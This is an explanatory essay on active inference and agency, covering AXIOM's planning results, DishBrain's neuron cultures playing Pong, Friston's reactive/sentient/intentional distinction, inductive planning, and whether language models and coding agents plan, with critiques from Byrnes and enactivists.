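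The improvement in Cross is misleading, though. Without the information-gain term, the agent collided with a few cars and then stopped trying to cross, so it lost few points but could no longer discover the reward on the other side. The agent didn't solve the game with the term either. Once it had merged its experiences of moving safely, it had little left to learn from them, so the cars attracted it more than the unexplored far side. When VERSES switched off merging but kept information gain, the agent explored the top of the screen and its score rose to −34.

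Merging mattered far more in Gold and Hunt. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's performance in these two games therefore depends much more on a model that generalises than on the information-gain term. However, the games are a weak test of that term, because VERSES designed them so that agents could succeed without difficult exploration. In Explode, the term influenced behaviour only for the first few hundred steps.

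#### The cost of looking ahead

Planning with 512 sequences took AXIOM about half a second per move, roughly 30 times as long as updating its model. At that rate, 10,000 moves would take an hour and a half, although *AXIOM* elsewhere reports that a full run takes about 30 minutes. Using 64 sequences halved the planning time, and VERSES found no significant loss of performance. In games that need so little search, a policy network may be able to learn to replace the planner.

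### When the reward moves

A learned policy saves computation at each decision, but it still reflects the goals and circumstances it was trained under. For example, suppose a rat can enter the left or right arm of a maze and always knows where the food is. Its log preference is +2 for food and −2 for an empty arm. The rat has nothing to learn from either arm, so when the food is on the left, the EFE is −2 for the left arm and +2 for the right. With a precision of 1, a rat that plans goes left 98% of the time, and a network trained on its choices learns to do the same.

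An experimenter then moves the food to the right arm while the rat watches. The two EFE scores swap, and the planner now goes left only 2% of the time. The network does not use the food's location, so it still goes left 98% of the time.

A planner with a habit prior falls in between. If each action starts with a count of 1 and the rat has gone left $n$ times, the log odds of going left are $\ln(n+1) - 4$, where $\ln(n+1)$ comes from the habit and $-4$ from the new scores.

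| Rat | Goes left while the food is on the left | Goes left just after the food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 98% | 2% |
| Planner with a habit, 20 repetitions | nearly 100% | 28% |
| Planner with a habit, 100 repetitions | nearly 100% | 65% |
| Policy network | 98% | 98% |

After about 54 repetitions, the habit outweighs the new scores, and the rat usually goes to the empty arm even though it has calculated that the other one is better. The habit can fade quickly in this version. After 100 repetitions, a single visit to the right arm doubles that arm's count and lowers the chance of going left to 48%.

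The network's failure depends on what its training left out. If the food had sometimes been on the right during training, and the network had received the food's position as an input, the rat would have gone right immediately, without comparing options. Designers can therefore prepare a policy for changes they foresee. A planner can also handle some changes that nobody foresaw, because it can combine a new fact or preference with the rest of its model.

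But planning is only as adaptable as that model. Suppose the rat doesn't see the food move, and estimates its position by counting how often it has been in each arm. After 100 trials with the food on the left, the rat would need another 100 with the food on the right before the two arms looked equally good. During that time, the planner would do little better than the network. To adapt faster, the planner would need a model that allows for the food having moved.

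VERSES changed the colours or shapes of all the objects halfway through training. AXIOM coped well with new shapes. New colours often lowered its score for a while, because it treated familiar objects as new and had to relearn how they behaved. BBF seemed unaffected, perhaps because it had learned little by then. These tests didn't change the rewards or rules, so they don't show whether a planner adapts better than a learned policy when the goal changes.

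de Tinguy, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation using Active Inference*, chose planning because they expected it to adapt better. Their agent learns how rooms connect instead of learning the best route through them. To keep the cost down, it plans first over places and then over the movements within each place.

### Planning done in advance

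An agent that uses habits, stored plans or a policy network relies on an earlier evaluation of consequences. Planning requires comparing consequences before acting, but "before" could cover only the previous second or the whole of training. Whether such an agent does without planning therefore depends on how much of its history we count.

If planning during training counts, whether a policy network depends on planning varies with the training method. Fountas and colleagues' network learns to imitate a search that compares predicted futures, so planning took place before the network could act well. An evolution strategy can produce an equally good policy by trying variations and keeping the ones that work. It compares actual results and never has to predict what a different action would lead to. A good policy therefore doesn't prove that planning took place, even during training.

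The distinction is clearer, and makes a difference to behaviour, if planning includes only what happens at the time of the decision. The rat with a network and the rat that plans enter the same arm every day until the food moves. After that, only the rat that plans can use what it has seen. In this narrower sense, an agent with a trained policy acts without planning. It still depends on an earlier evaluation of consequences, and if it has kept no model, it can't redo that evaluation when circumstances change.

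## Neurons playing Pong: reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Living neurons have no program that researchers could read to see whether they compare futures or follow a stored policy. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which a layer of neurons in a dish moves the paddle in a simple version of Pong. The team, which was led by the Australian company Cortical Labs and included Friston, wanted to test the free energy principle's prediction that neurons will learn to avoid activity that brings them unpredictable input. Friston and other colleagues later simulated the task and used it to distinguish three kinds of behaviour, only two of which involve planning.

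### The DishBrain experiment

The researchers grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, with up to about a million cells on each. They stimulated one of eight electrodes to signal the ball's position along the paddle's line of movement, and the pulses came faster as the ball approached. Activity in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of random stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction. This design avoids the need for a reward, which would be difficult to provide because nobody knows what would work as one for a dish of neurons.

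The main experiment compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 over 399 sessions. It had three controls: chips with growth medium but no cells, neurons that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and paddles that a computer moved at random. Only the cultures that received the full game increased their average number of hits per rally, and by the later period they outperformed every control. The human cultures had started worse than the chips with no cells. The improvement was statistically clear, but rallies stayed short, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each new session.

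A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Cultures improved over a session only if misses brought random stimulation. When misses brought silence instead, the cultures did not improve significantly, but they still did better than cultures for which the ball bounced back and play continued. Information about the ball's position was therefore not enough for learning; the neurons' activity also had to affect the input they received.

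These results fit the prediction, but recordings from the neurons support it less clearly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of neural activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after random stimulation, as they had expected, but it was even higher after silence, which led to less learning than random stimulation did. They describe the evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

They also suggest a simpler mechanism. High firing rates can strengthen the connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might have stabilised the activity that produced it, while the noise after a miss disrupted the activity that led to the miss. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, similarly interprets the experiment as the reinforcement of random firing that happened to move the paddle correctly. A culture that learned like this would acquire a policy without modelling how its activity affects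 the paddle. Longer rallies alone can't distinguish this from planning. Kagan and colleagues mention in a video caption that the paddle often moved to where the ball would return before the ball had reached the back wall. Either anticipation or a learned response to the ball's position could explain this movement.

### The dispute over "sentient"

Kagan and colleagues said the cultures met a formal definition of sentience because they were "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The researchers did not claim that the cultures were conscious (Medical Xpress, 2022).

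In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 colleagues defended the negative reaction among scientists and questioned the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. They also accused the team of misrepresenting and overselling its findings through its choice of terms, according to Josepine Fernow's summary of the exchange on The Ethics Blog.

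Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a "deflationary", technical sense, like "surprise" in this literature. They noted that researchers had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and suggested that papers include glossaries.

With a glossary, other scientists would know what the authors meant, but "sentience" usually suggests a capacity for feeling, which is why people care whether something has it. Fernow describes another letter, in which Rommelfanger, Ramos and Salles warned that technical definitions are lost when a word enters public debate. The team's definition is also easy to meet. The science magazine Cosmos explained it by comparing the culture's response to a knee-jerk reflex.

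### Three kinds of behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition of sentient behaviour, which excludes a knee jerk. Its examples of reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour are tentative.

| Kind | How the agent chooses | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | fulfils present predictions, or looks up an action for its current state | thermostats, reinforcement learning without a model |
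| Sentient | predicts the sensory consequences of its actions and favours low EFE | insects, the Pong cultures |
| Intentional | also rules out actions that lead away from a chosen end state | mammals |

In this scheme, a system can act without planning, as reactive systems do. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, similarly hold that minimising VFE is enough for reflexes, while more sophisticated actions and sequences of actions require planning. Friston is an author of both papers. The claim about planning is too strong if it concerns behaviour, since the mountain car and trained policy networks produce long sequences of useful actions without looking ahead.

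### Simulated Pong

Friston and colleagues simulated Pong in a box of 5 by 6 squares. The ball moved diagonally, one square at a time, and the paddle could move one square left or right or stay still. The agent observed 30 pixels, which showed random values after a miss. The researchers started it with a model that had three actions and a loop of 40 hidden states, matching the 40 steps the ball takes to repeat its path in a box of this size. The agent learned what each state looked like by counting which observations accompanied it.

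The agent missed every ball for the first 150 time steps. By the end of 512 steps (representing about two minutes), it had produced rallies of up to seven hits. According to Friston and colleagues, the agent learned that misses lead to unpredictable observations, which makes misses ambiguous and gives them a high EFE. The agent therefore avoided misses, although nobody had rewarded it for hits.

However, ambiguity alone doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid a miss. If the agent knows the hidden state and has no preferences among observations, unpredictable observations raise ambiguity but lower risk by the same amount, so the EFE does not change. The agent has a reason to avoid a miss only if it is unsure of the hidden state, and so can learn from clear observations, or if it prefers some observations to others.

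In a wider and shallower box, 8 by 4, the same agent managed rallies of at most four. It looked only one step ahead, so it often reacted too late to reach the ball. Friston and colleagues then gave it an intention to be in the states where the paddle hits the ball. It had rallies of four to six after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes. Friston and colleagues suggest that the living cultures might count as sentient but not intentional, because they never showed sustained play of this kind.

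That inference treats an agent's skill as a sign of its mechanism, which the game doesn't justify. The ball and the paddle both move sideways one square at a time, so once the paddle is under the ball, it can stay there by copying the ball's sideways moves. A fixed rule that responds to the ball's position and direction would never miss, even in the harder game, so a reactive agent could outplay the sentient one. Friston and colleagues mention the strategy of staying under the ball, but say only that their agent did not develop it.

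They also claim to show that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. But their simulations compare active inference agents with and without intentions, and include no reinforcement learning agent.

### Inductive planning

Friston and colleagues call their method for pursuing an intention *inductive planning*. It works backwards from the goal, as dynamic programming does, but tracks only which states can lead to the goal.

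1. The designer specifies an intended hidden state $h$, such as a location in a maze.

2. The agent lists the transitions between states that its actions make possible. It treats any transition whose probability exceeds a small threshold as possible and ignores the rest.

3. It finds the states from which it could reach $h$ in one move, then those from which it could do so in two, and so on:
$$I_0 = \{h\}, \qquad I_{n+1} = I_n \cup \{s : \text{some action can lead from } s \text{ into } I_n\}.$$

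4. It stops when the set includes its present state. The number of rounds, $n$, is the length of the shortest route to the goal.

5. It marks every state outside $I_{n-1}$ as ineligible for the next move, because entering one would mean leaving the shortest route.

6. It gives each action a penalty $H(a)$, the expected cost of landing in an ineligible state, and chooses with probability
$$P(a) = \sigma\big(-G(a) - H(a)\big).$$

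7. After moving, it repeats the procedure from its new state.

In an example with 100 squares, the agent is 12 moves from its target, so its next square must be no more than 11 moves from the target. The agent still uses expected free energy to choose between eligible squares, but it needs to calculate this only one step ahead because the backward search has already excluded the dead ends.

The method needs precise beliefs about the present state and about what each action can lead to. The simplified maze with a cue shows what happens without them. Suppose the rat intends to be in the arm that holds the reward, and an ineligible state costs 10. From the centre, the goal is one move away whichever side it is on. Each arm has an even chance of being the wrong one, so it receives a penalty of 5, while the cue is certainly not the goal and receives the full 10. Adding the earlier EFE scores gives

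$$\text{arm: } -0.37 + 5 = 4.63, \qquad \text{cue: } -0.69 + 10 = 9.31.$$

The intentional rat therefore gambles on an arm, while the sentient rat goes to the cue. A designer could make visiting the cue an intermediate goal, but would then have to set the value of the information by hand. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only agents that know how states change and have precisely stated goals.

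### A maze and the Tower of Hanoi

In their maze simulation, the agent could observe only whether its current square was white or black, and it found black squares aversive. It first explored for 256 steps without a target, moving to unvisited squares to gain information, and covered the whole maze before revisiting any square. The researchers then gave it a target and let it search backwards for up to 32 steps. With a mild preference for white squares, it took a short cut across one black square. With a stronger preference, it excluded moves onto black squares from its search and took a permitted route of about 20 steps. An intention can therefore be combined with ordinary preferences about what happens on the way.

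The Tower of Hanoi simulation compared planning with and without an intention. The agent had to rearrange four coloured balls on three towers to match a target, with 360 possible arrangements. Both versions evaluated EFE only one move ahead and had 12 moves for each of the same 100 problems. The agent without inductive planning preferred arrangements that looked like the target. It solved problems that needed up to four moves but failed on longer ones, where the balls may have to look less like the target before they can match it. The agent with inductive planning solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more. It could search back 64 moves within milliseconds.

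The comparison shows that a backward search helps, but it doesn't test whether this form of backward search is better than another. Friston and colleagues attribute the difference to setting goals over hidden states instead of observations. But every arrangement in this task looks different, so the designer could have specified the same goal as an observation. Either way, standard dynamic programming could work backwards through the 360 states.

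### Other places to draw the line

In their 2018 paper on Markov blankets, Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish *mere* from *adaptive* active inference. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam are an example of mere active inference, because they gradually synchronise and an observer can describe each as inferring the other's motion. An adaptive system has a model that extends into the future, and it can choose actions that change how the environment affects it. This distinction captures an important difference between clocks and animals, but a bacterium is harder to classify. It finds food by swimming in the same direction while the concentration of food rises and turning at random when it falls. It changes its own circumstances, as an adaptive system does, but it only needs to compare the present with the recent past.

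Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) propose *counterfactual depth*, the capacity to represent what would happen under actions the agent has not taken, as a criterion for cognition. Friston and colleagues include the same capacity in their definition of sentient behaviour. The argument for this criterion is that the capacity makes a practical difference, as it did for the planning rat when its food moved. But a creature without this capacity could still be an agent, because Corcoran and colleagues' criterion is for cognition, not agency.

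Enactive accounts of agency start from self-maintenance. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it, and it acts as an agent when it regulates how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. A bacterium does this without planning. An argument for these accounts is that they explain why a goal belongs to the agent, whereas in Friston and colleagues' work the designers choose the intended state. The Pong cultures are hard to classify under these accounts, because the cells are alive but the researchers feed them no matter how badly they play.

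Applying these criteria, and the broad one from Friston and colleagues' 2009 paper, to four systems gives different groupings:

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | Pong culture | Tower of Hanoi agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and changes its surroundings | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares consequences of possible actions | no | probably not | unknown | yes |
| Works back from an end state | no | no | no evidence | yes |
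| Acts to maintain itself | no | yes | not by playing | no |

The criteria do not form a single scale. The Tower of Hanoi agent looks furthest ahead but has no stake in the result, while a bacterium's survival depends on what it does. Someone who thinks agency requires planning and someone who thinks it requires self-maintenance may agree on every fact in the table. (The physics argument's "strange particles" add another grouping, which doesn't depend on foresight either.)

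### Discovered or stipulated

Friston and colleagues say they defined "sentient" and "intentional" so that they could apply the terms to generative models, but some of the resulting boundaries are hard to justify. For example, they class KL control as reactive. This method assumes that the agent already knows its present state, but it does look ahead, because it chooses actions by comparing anticipated states with preferred ones. They also say that a baby "could not, by definition, act intentionally", because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. Most people would take a baby reaching for a toy as evidence against that definition.

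The categories also concern mechanisms, although their names refer to behaviour. If the Tower of Hanoi agent stored the best move for every arrangement and target, it would play exactly as before but count as reactive. Researchers can still discover whether a system calculates the consequences of its actions or looks up stored actions, whatever they call the two cases.

Psychologists investigate this in animals by changing the value of an outcome and watching whether behaviour changes before the animal experiences the new outcome through its own actions. Researchers could adapt the test to DishBrain. Once a culture had learned to play, they could disconnect it from the paddle and deliver random stimulation after hits and regular bursts after misses. When they reconnected it, a culture that used a model of consequences should start avoiding the ball immediately, whereas one with only strengthened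 responses should keep hitting the ball until its own hits brought random stimulation. The stimulation might itself alter the learned responses, so the result would need careful interpretation. The test would also have to fit into one session, because the cultures showed no reliable memory between sessions.

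## Language models and the debate over artificial agency

Researchers can inspect and change every internal value of a language model, whereas nobody can read a program in a neuron culture. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, from the text before it. During the main stage of training, it lowers the average surprise of the next word, $-\ln P(o)$, the quantity that VFE bounds. Developers then train it further to answer questions and complete tasks. EFE normally plays no part in either stage.

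*The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as an architecture for building intelligent systems from active inference as a theory of agency. The architecture could be useful even if the theory explained nothing about agents built in other ways. Language models are a test of the theory because their developers did not design them to fit it.

### Passive predictors or atypical agents

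Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, call generative AI passive. In their view, language models and living organisms both use generative models, but an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions. *Shared worlds, shared minds* gives the example of eye movements, which come before most of what a person sees. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that an organism constantly tests its model by intervening in the world, and that genuine understanding depends on this.

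A model that learns only from records can misjudge the effects of its own actions. Suppose a blown fuse causes 30% of a machine's breakdowns. Engineers can see a warning light that identifies the cause, so they replace the fuse only when it has blown, and the repair works 95% of the time. If the written records leave out the light, a model that learns from them will predict that replacing the fuse works 95% of the time. But if it replaces the fuse on every broken machine, the repair will work less than 30% of the time. The model has treated its own choice to replace the fuse as evidence that the fuse has blown, which only an engineer's choice would be.

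Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think the difference between language models and active inference agents is mostly one of degree. They treat a model's training text as its sensory input and its outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket. The outputs affect the world when people publish them, follow a chatbot's plan, connect the model to other software or pick up an idea from it. Some of these effects reach the text that later models learn from. Kulveit and colleagues still call language models atypical active inference agents, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, which made the path from action back to perception slow and weak.

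They also use the comparison to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They ask the reader to imagine someone who only overhears conversation, which jumps every few minutes to another speaker, year and context. Fantasy would seem as real to this listener as current affairs. They suggest presenting training documents more systematically and separating a model's own words from the user's. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer no experiment that compares it with others.

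### Agents that use tools

The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 have a much faster loop. Each is a language model inside a program that carries out its commands and returns the results as text. The agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, and it may continue for hours. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines a physical agent by a closed loop in which its actions change the environment that produces its next sensations. A coding agent has such a loop without a physical body. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a system can be situated in the world without a tangible body.

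They had partly anticipated this, counting web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of the loop. For a full version, they required the results of a deployed model's actions to influence its later training. This is a stricter condition than active inference usually imposes. The rat in the simplified maze visits the cue, updates its beliefs and chooses an arm without changing its model of the maze. A coding agent does something comparable when it reads an error message and revises its fix, and the message in its context takes the place of the rat's observation.

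These agents therefore no longer behave passively, although their underlying models learned passively from text. Training is becoming less passive too, since developers now also let models attempt tasks with tools and reinforce the attempts that succeed. A model trained this way on the broken machine would learn that replacing the fuse usually fails. *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (MindBlog, 2024) reprints the highlights of Pezzulo and colleagues' article, which suggest that future systems might learn through embodied engagement before passive training or instead of it. Developers of language models have mostly started with passive training.

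Kulveit and colleagues also predicted, more boldly, that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to match what they predict, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. Tool-using agents don't test this, because developers did try to make them more like agents and rewarded them for completing tasks.

The argument for it also has a gap. The thermostat's update rule contained the factor $\partial o/\partial a$, the effect of its action on what it senses. Ordinary training on text adjusts the model while the text stays fixed, so its update rule has no such factor. Suppose a chatbot uses an unusual phrase, people repeat it online, and next year's model predicts it easily. Training still never rewarded the earlier model for choosing words that would spread. Kulveit and colleagues' third route to a closed loop, in which a model learns continuously from users' responses, might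 create such an incentive, depending on the learning rule.

### Whether these agents plan

A tool-using agent can plan in its written reasoning. Before changing a program, it may describe two repairs, predict what each would break and choose the safer one. This fits the definition of planning if the written comparison influences the choice. A model can also write a comparison that has little effect on what it does, so the text alone isn't enough to show that it planned. Researchers can test for this influence by altering one of the written predictions and seeing whether the agent chooses differently.

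*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also reports evidence of preparation inside a network. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". They tracked *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

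The interventions show that the model represented a word it had not yet written and that this representation shaped the words leading up to it. Learning to predict text could produce this ability, because the middle of a line is easier to predict if one knows how the line will end. An agent can therefore prepare for its future outputs without explicitly minimising expected free energy.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model plans by comparing consequences. Two candidate rhymes were active at once, but the researchers did not show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. A learned association could have supplied the rhymes, and a learned policy could have written towards the more active one. The result also does not count against EFE as a description, because an agent can score well on EFE without calculating it.

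Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, tested how well language models gather information. In a task resembling Twenty Questions, a model has to identify a hidden item in a table by asking about one attribute at a time, and each answer rules out some candidates. With eight candidates left, a yes-or-no question that divides them evenly gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single candidate from the other seven gives 0.54 bits on average. Dutta and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average.

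The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The tables had between 25 and 300 items. All the models reduced their uncertainty as they asked questions, but they asked more than the optimal strategy required. They had no tools, whereas an agent that can run code could store the items and filter them exactly.

Dutta and colleagues call the number of extra questions the *planning gap*. It measures efficiency, not whether a model looks ahead. A model that always asked the question that divides the candidates most evenly would often come close to the optimum. In the yes-or-no version, minimising one-step EFE gives the same rule, because the answers are certain and no answer is preferable to another. Dutta and colleagues point out that this rule can be suboptimal over a whole game. A model could therefore minimise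 one-step EFE perfectly and still have a planning gap.

### EFE as a layer around a language model

Developers can also have a separate program do the planning. Dutta and colleagues propose a control layer that keeps probabilities for what the user wants and compares acting now with asking a question, searching a document or calling a tool. If the agent has no preference among the possible answers, it should ask only when

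$$I > \lambda c,$$

where $I$ is the expected information gain, $c$ is the cost of asking and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. They also give a version for cases where the agent knows how bad each mistake would be. The agent then compares the cost with the expected reduction in losses, which is close to the value of information that Wei distinguished from information gain.

They tried a simplified version on product descriptions. The user wanted a particular tone, length and format but had not said which. A program chose up to three questions and simulated the answers, and a language model then wrote the description. With the best settings, 37.5% of descriptions passed an automatic check, compared with about 4% when the program asked nothing. However, each description took about twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

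The check ignored tone. All three details were equally uncertain at the start, so information gain alone gave the program no reason to ask about format before tone. In the successful version, the researchers set the importance of format to 1, length to 0.6 and tone to 0.25. The experiment supports asking selected questions before writing, but the researchers' weights partly determined which questions the program selected.

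*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) uses expected free energy (EFE) to choose a conversational system's next move. The score favours replies that should reveal more about the user's state and lead to preferred responses. The paper explains that EFE replaces the model's ordinary predictions with desired outcomes, and calls this substitution "the central modeling step of active inference". In such a system, planning comes from a step its designers added, and the language model does not have to work that way internally.

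### The charge of emptiness

If any behaviour counts as minimising free energy, the theory explains little about language models or anything else. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that proponents, including Friston, accept this. Mathematical theorems are also tautologies in his sense, so he asks whether the principle is useful. He compares it with Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries and which physicists would struggle to do without. He has not yet seen the free energy principle make any claim about the brain's algorithms easier to understand.

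Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control the same heater. Suppose they are set to 18 and 20 degrees. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, the room stays near 18 degrees. If either can switch it on, the room stays near 20. Someone who treated the settings as two equally precise predictions might expect 19 degrees, which is wrong in both cases. A modeller could include the wiring in the generative model, but would first have to understand the control circuit.

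Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, defends the free energy principle as a general framework. He argues that safety researchers don't know what architecture future AI systems will have, so they need concepts that apply to reinforcement learners, language models and swarms. He thinks active inference provides these concepts by treating goals as beliefs about the future. He also cites DishBrain as a result that is hard to explain otherwise, although a simpler explanation is that successful activity was strengthened.

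Leventov concedes an important part of the dispute by treating active inference as a theory of agency that the free energy principle inspired but did not imply. He finds the usual step from the principle to the theory unconvincing. On this view, agents' goals and their tendency to minimise EFE are assumptions that could be false of a particular agent, so active inference is not a tautology.

The claim that a language model agent minimises expected free energy (EFE) is testable only if the modeller fixes the agent's preferences in advance. Suppose a coding agent faces a failed test with two equally likely causes. It can read an error log that identifies the cause, or try one repair and see whether the test passes. Either action reveals the cause and so gains 0.69 nats of information. If the log preference is +1 for a pass, −2 for a failure and 0 for reading the error log, trying the repair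 has an EFE of −0.19 and reading the error log has an EFE of −0.69. The agent should then read the error log, because that action has the lower EFE. If the preferences for a pass and a failure are instead +2 and −1, trying the repair has an EFE of −1.19, and the agent should try it. An observer who chooses the preferences after watching the agent can therefore explain either action.

Byrnes later added that people can want things without expecting them, and vice versa, which he considers incompatible with the foundations of active inference. Keeping predictions and preferences separate, as Champion and colleagues do, avoids this problem but makes the theory less simple than it originally was.

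According to Kenny, a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language. An organism's predictions must also meet a requirement that ordinary text prediction lacks, which is that the organism's future sensations suit the kind of thing it is. A language model can accurately predict the next line of a sad story without preferring sad outcomes.

### Having something at stake

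Enactive philosophers raise the separate problem of what an agent's goals are based on. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, observe that organisms respond to what is relevant in their situation, an ability engineers have had trouble giving machines. They suggest that artificial agents would need *sensorimotor autonomy*, stable patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves and can provide a basis for norms and goals. A coding agent's goal comes from its training and instructions, and the agent loses nothing if its code still fails a test.

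Kiverstein and colleagues think enactive theories can explain meaning while the free energy principle supplies formal models of autonomy. The philosopher Kathryn Nave goes further in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), arguing that the framework is inadequate for explaining living organisms, according to New Books Network's summary of the book. The Transmitter reports in *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* that she looks instead to *constraint closure*, an idea about how living systems must be organised to survive. For example, the heart directs the flow of blood that keeps its own tissue alive, whereas a language model's answers don't maintain the computer it runs on.

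One reply is that a machine seems able to have at least some sensitivity to relevance without having a stake in the result. A coding agent, for example, often finds the right file among thousands, although its survival doesn't depend on the repair. The agent hasn't solved the general problem of relevance, since it may still overlook something that any experienced programmer would notice. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved that problem.

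Having something at stake may still matter for whether a goal is the agent's own. *Active inference goes to school* describes how active inference agents keep physiological quantities within bounds, which makes some opportunities, such as eating, meaningful to them. A designer could give software a comparable target, such as a battery level, and a score for missing it. But if the designer can change the target by typing another number, the score alone doesn't make the outcome matter to the software. This objection applies equally to an agent that calculates EFE and to a language model that doesn't.

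### Redundancy with reinforcement learning

Byrnes argues that active inference describes feedback controllers less clearly than control theory does, and agents trained on reward less clearly than reinforcement learning does. He also thinks that learning to predict and learning to act require different algorithms, because an agent can correct a failed prediction from what it observes, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked. Consistent with this distinction, developers train language models to predict text and often use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks.

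The two frameworks can nevertheless lead to the same equation. In a common form of fine-tuning, developers reward good replies while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities $P(y)$. If $R(y)$ is the reward for a reply and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

$$Q(y) \propto P(y)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the formula is planning as inference for a single reply. Suppose a model gives a vague answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20% of the time. If the helpful answer earns a reward of 2 and the vague one earns 0, the formula raises the probability of the helpful answer to 65%. Calling the reward a log preference doesn't change that number. The formula also has no term for information gain, so it doesn't support EFE.

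Leventov replies that active inference is more general, because it includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. He adds that control theory gives an incomplete account of brains and neural networks, which nobody designed part by part. Active inference may offer useful concepts for comparing such systems. But a framework that can reproduce any reinforcement learner's behaviour needs further assumptions to predict how a particular agent will behave. More modestly, Dutta and colleagues value active inference as a compact way to design agents that choose which evidence to gather, and say they do not treat it as a rival to reinforcement learning.

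### A prediction that rivals do not make

Researchers could test the theory by varying whether information is useful. Suppose an agent can give up 0.5 units of log preference to learn which of two equally likely possibilities is true, a gain of 0.69 nats. In one task the answer determines which action succeeds, and in another it affects nothing the agent cares about. An agent that minimises EFE should make this trade in both tasks, provided its model includes both uncertainties. An agent that maximises reward should make it only when the answer would improve its choice enough to outweigh the loss.

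The test would be fair only if researchers specified the agent's model and preferences beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could explain a refusal to pay by saying that the agent's model left out the irrelevant fact. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) suggest counting information gain only for observations about which the agent has preferences. This might stop the agent from seeking useless information, but it would also remove much of the difference between the two predictions. A reinforcement learner with the same information bonus would also pass the test, so a positive result would support EFE's formula more than active inference as a separate theory.

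Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about closed loops offers a clearer contrast with reinforcement learning. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model continuously by prediction alone, with no reward. One copy's outputs would influence the text it received next, and the other would receive a recording of the same text. If only the first copy began to steer its surroundings towards text it could predict, this would support the claim that prediction in a closed loop leads to agency. Reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect such steering without a reward, so researchers would also need to show that the learning rule had not rewarded it in some hidden way.

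Kulveit and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Dutta and colleagues compared language models with an optimal questioner, but did not ask whether expected free energy (EFE) predicts the models' questions better than rival theories. EFE could hardly have done so in their task, where minimising one-step EFE is the same as the older rule of maximising information gain.

### Claims about safety

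In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Friston and colleagues argue that active inference agents are unusually easy to explain, because an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs, preferences and scores and trace how they led to an action. They also propose empowerment as a measure of agency, and say that as empowerment rises, governance has to shift from external controls to influence over the agent's preferences.

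The evidence comes from a small T-maze simulation in which the researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand. The agent begins with 1 bit of empowerment, because it expects the same mixture of cheese and shock from either arm and so has only two distinguishable options. Its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits when it visits the cue, and falls to 0 when it enters an arm, because it cannot leave. Wilson and colleagues call these values intermediate, high and low agency, respectively.

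The same agent can therefore have all three levels of agency in one trial, so the measure reflects the agent's situation at least as much as the agent itself. It also depends on what the agent can observe. Wilson and colleagues report that in pymdp's version of the maze, where observations include the agent's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They did not test any form of governance or any language model. Locking the door to an arm would restrict the high-agency rat as effectively as it would the others.

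The claim about explanation is better supported for small models whose states have clear labels, and it doesn't automatically extend to a language model with an EFE layer around it. An observer could read the layer's probabilities and see why it chose to ask a question, but the question's wording would still come from a network whose internal states lack such labels.

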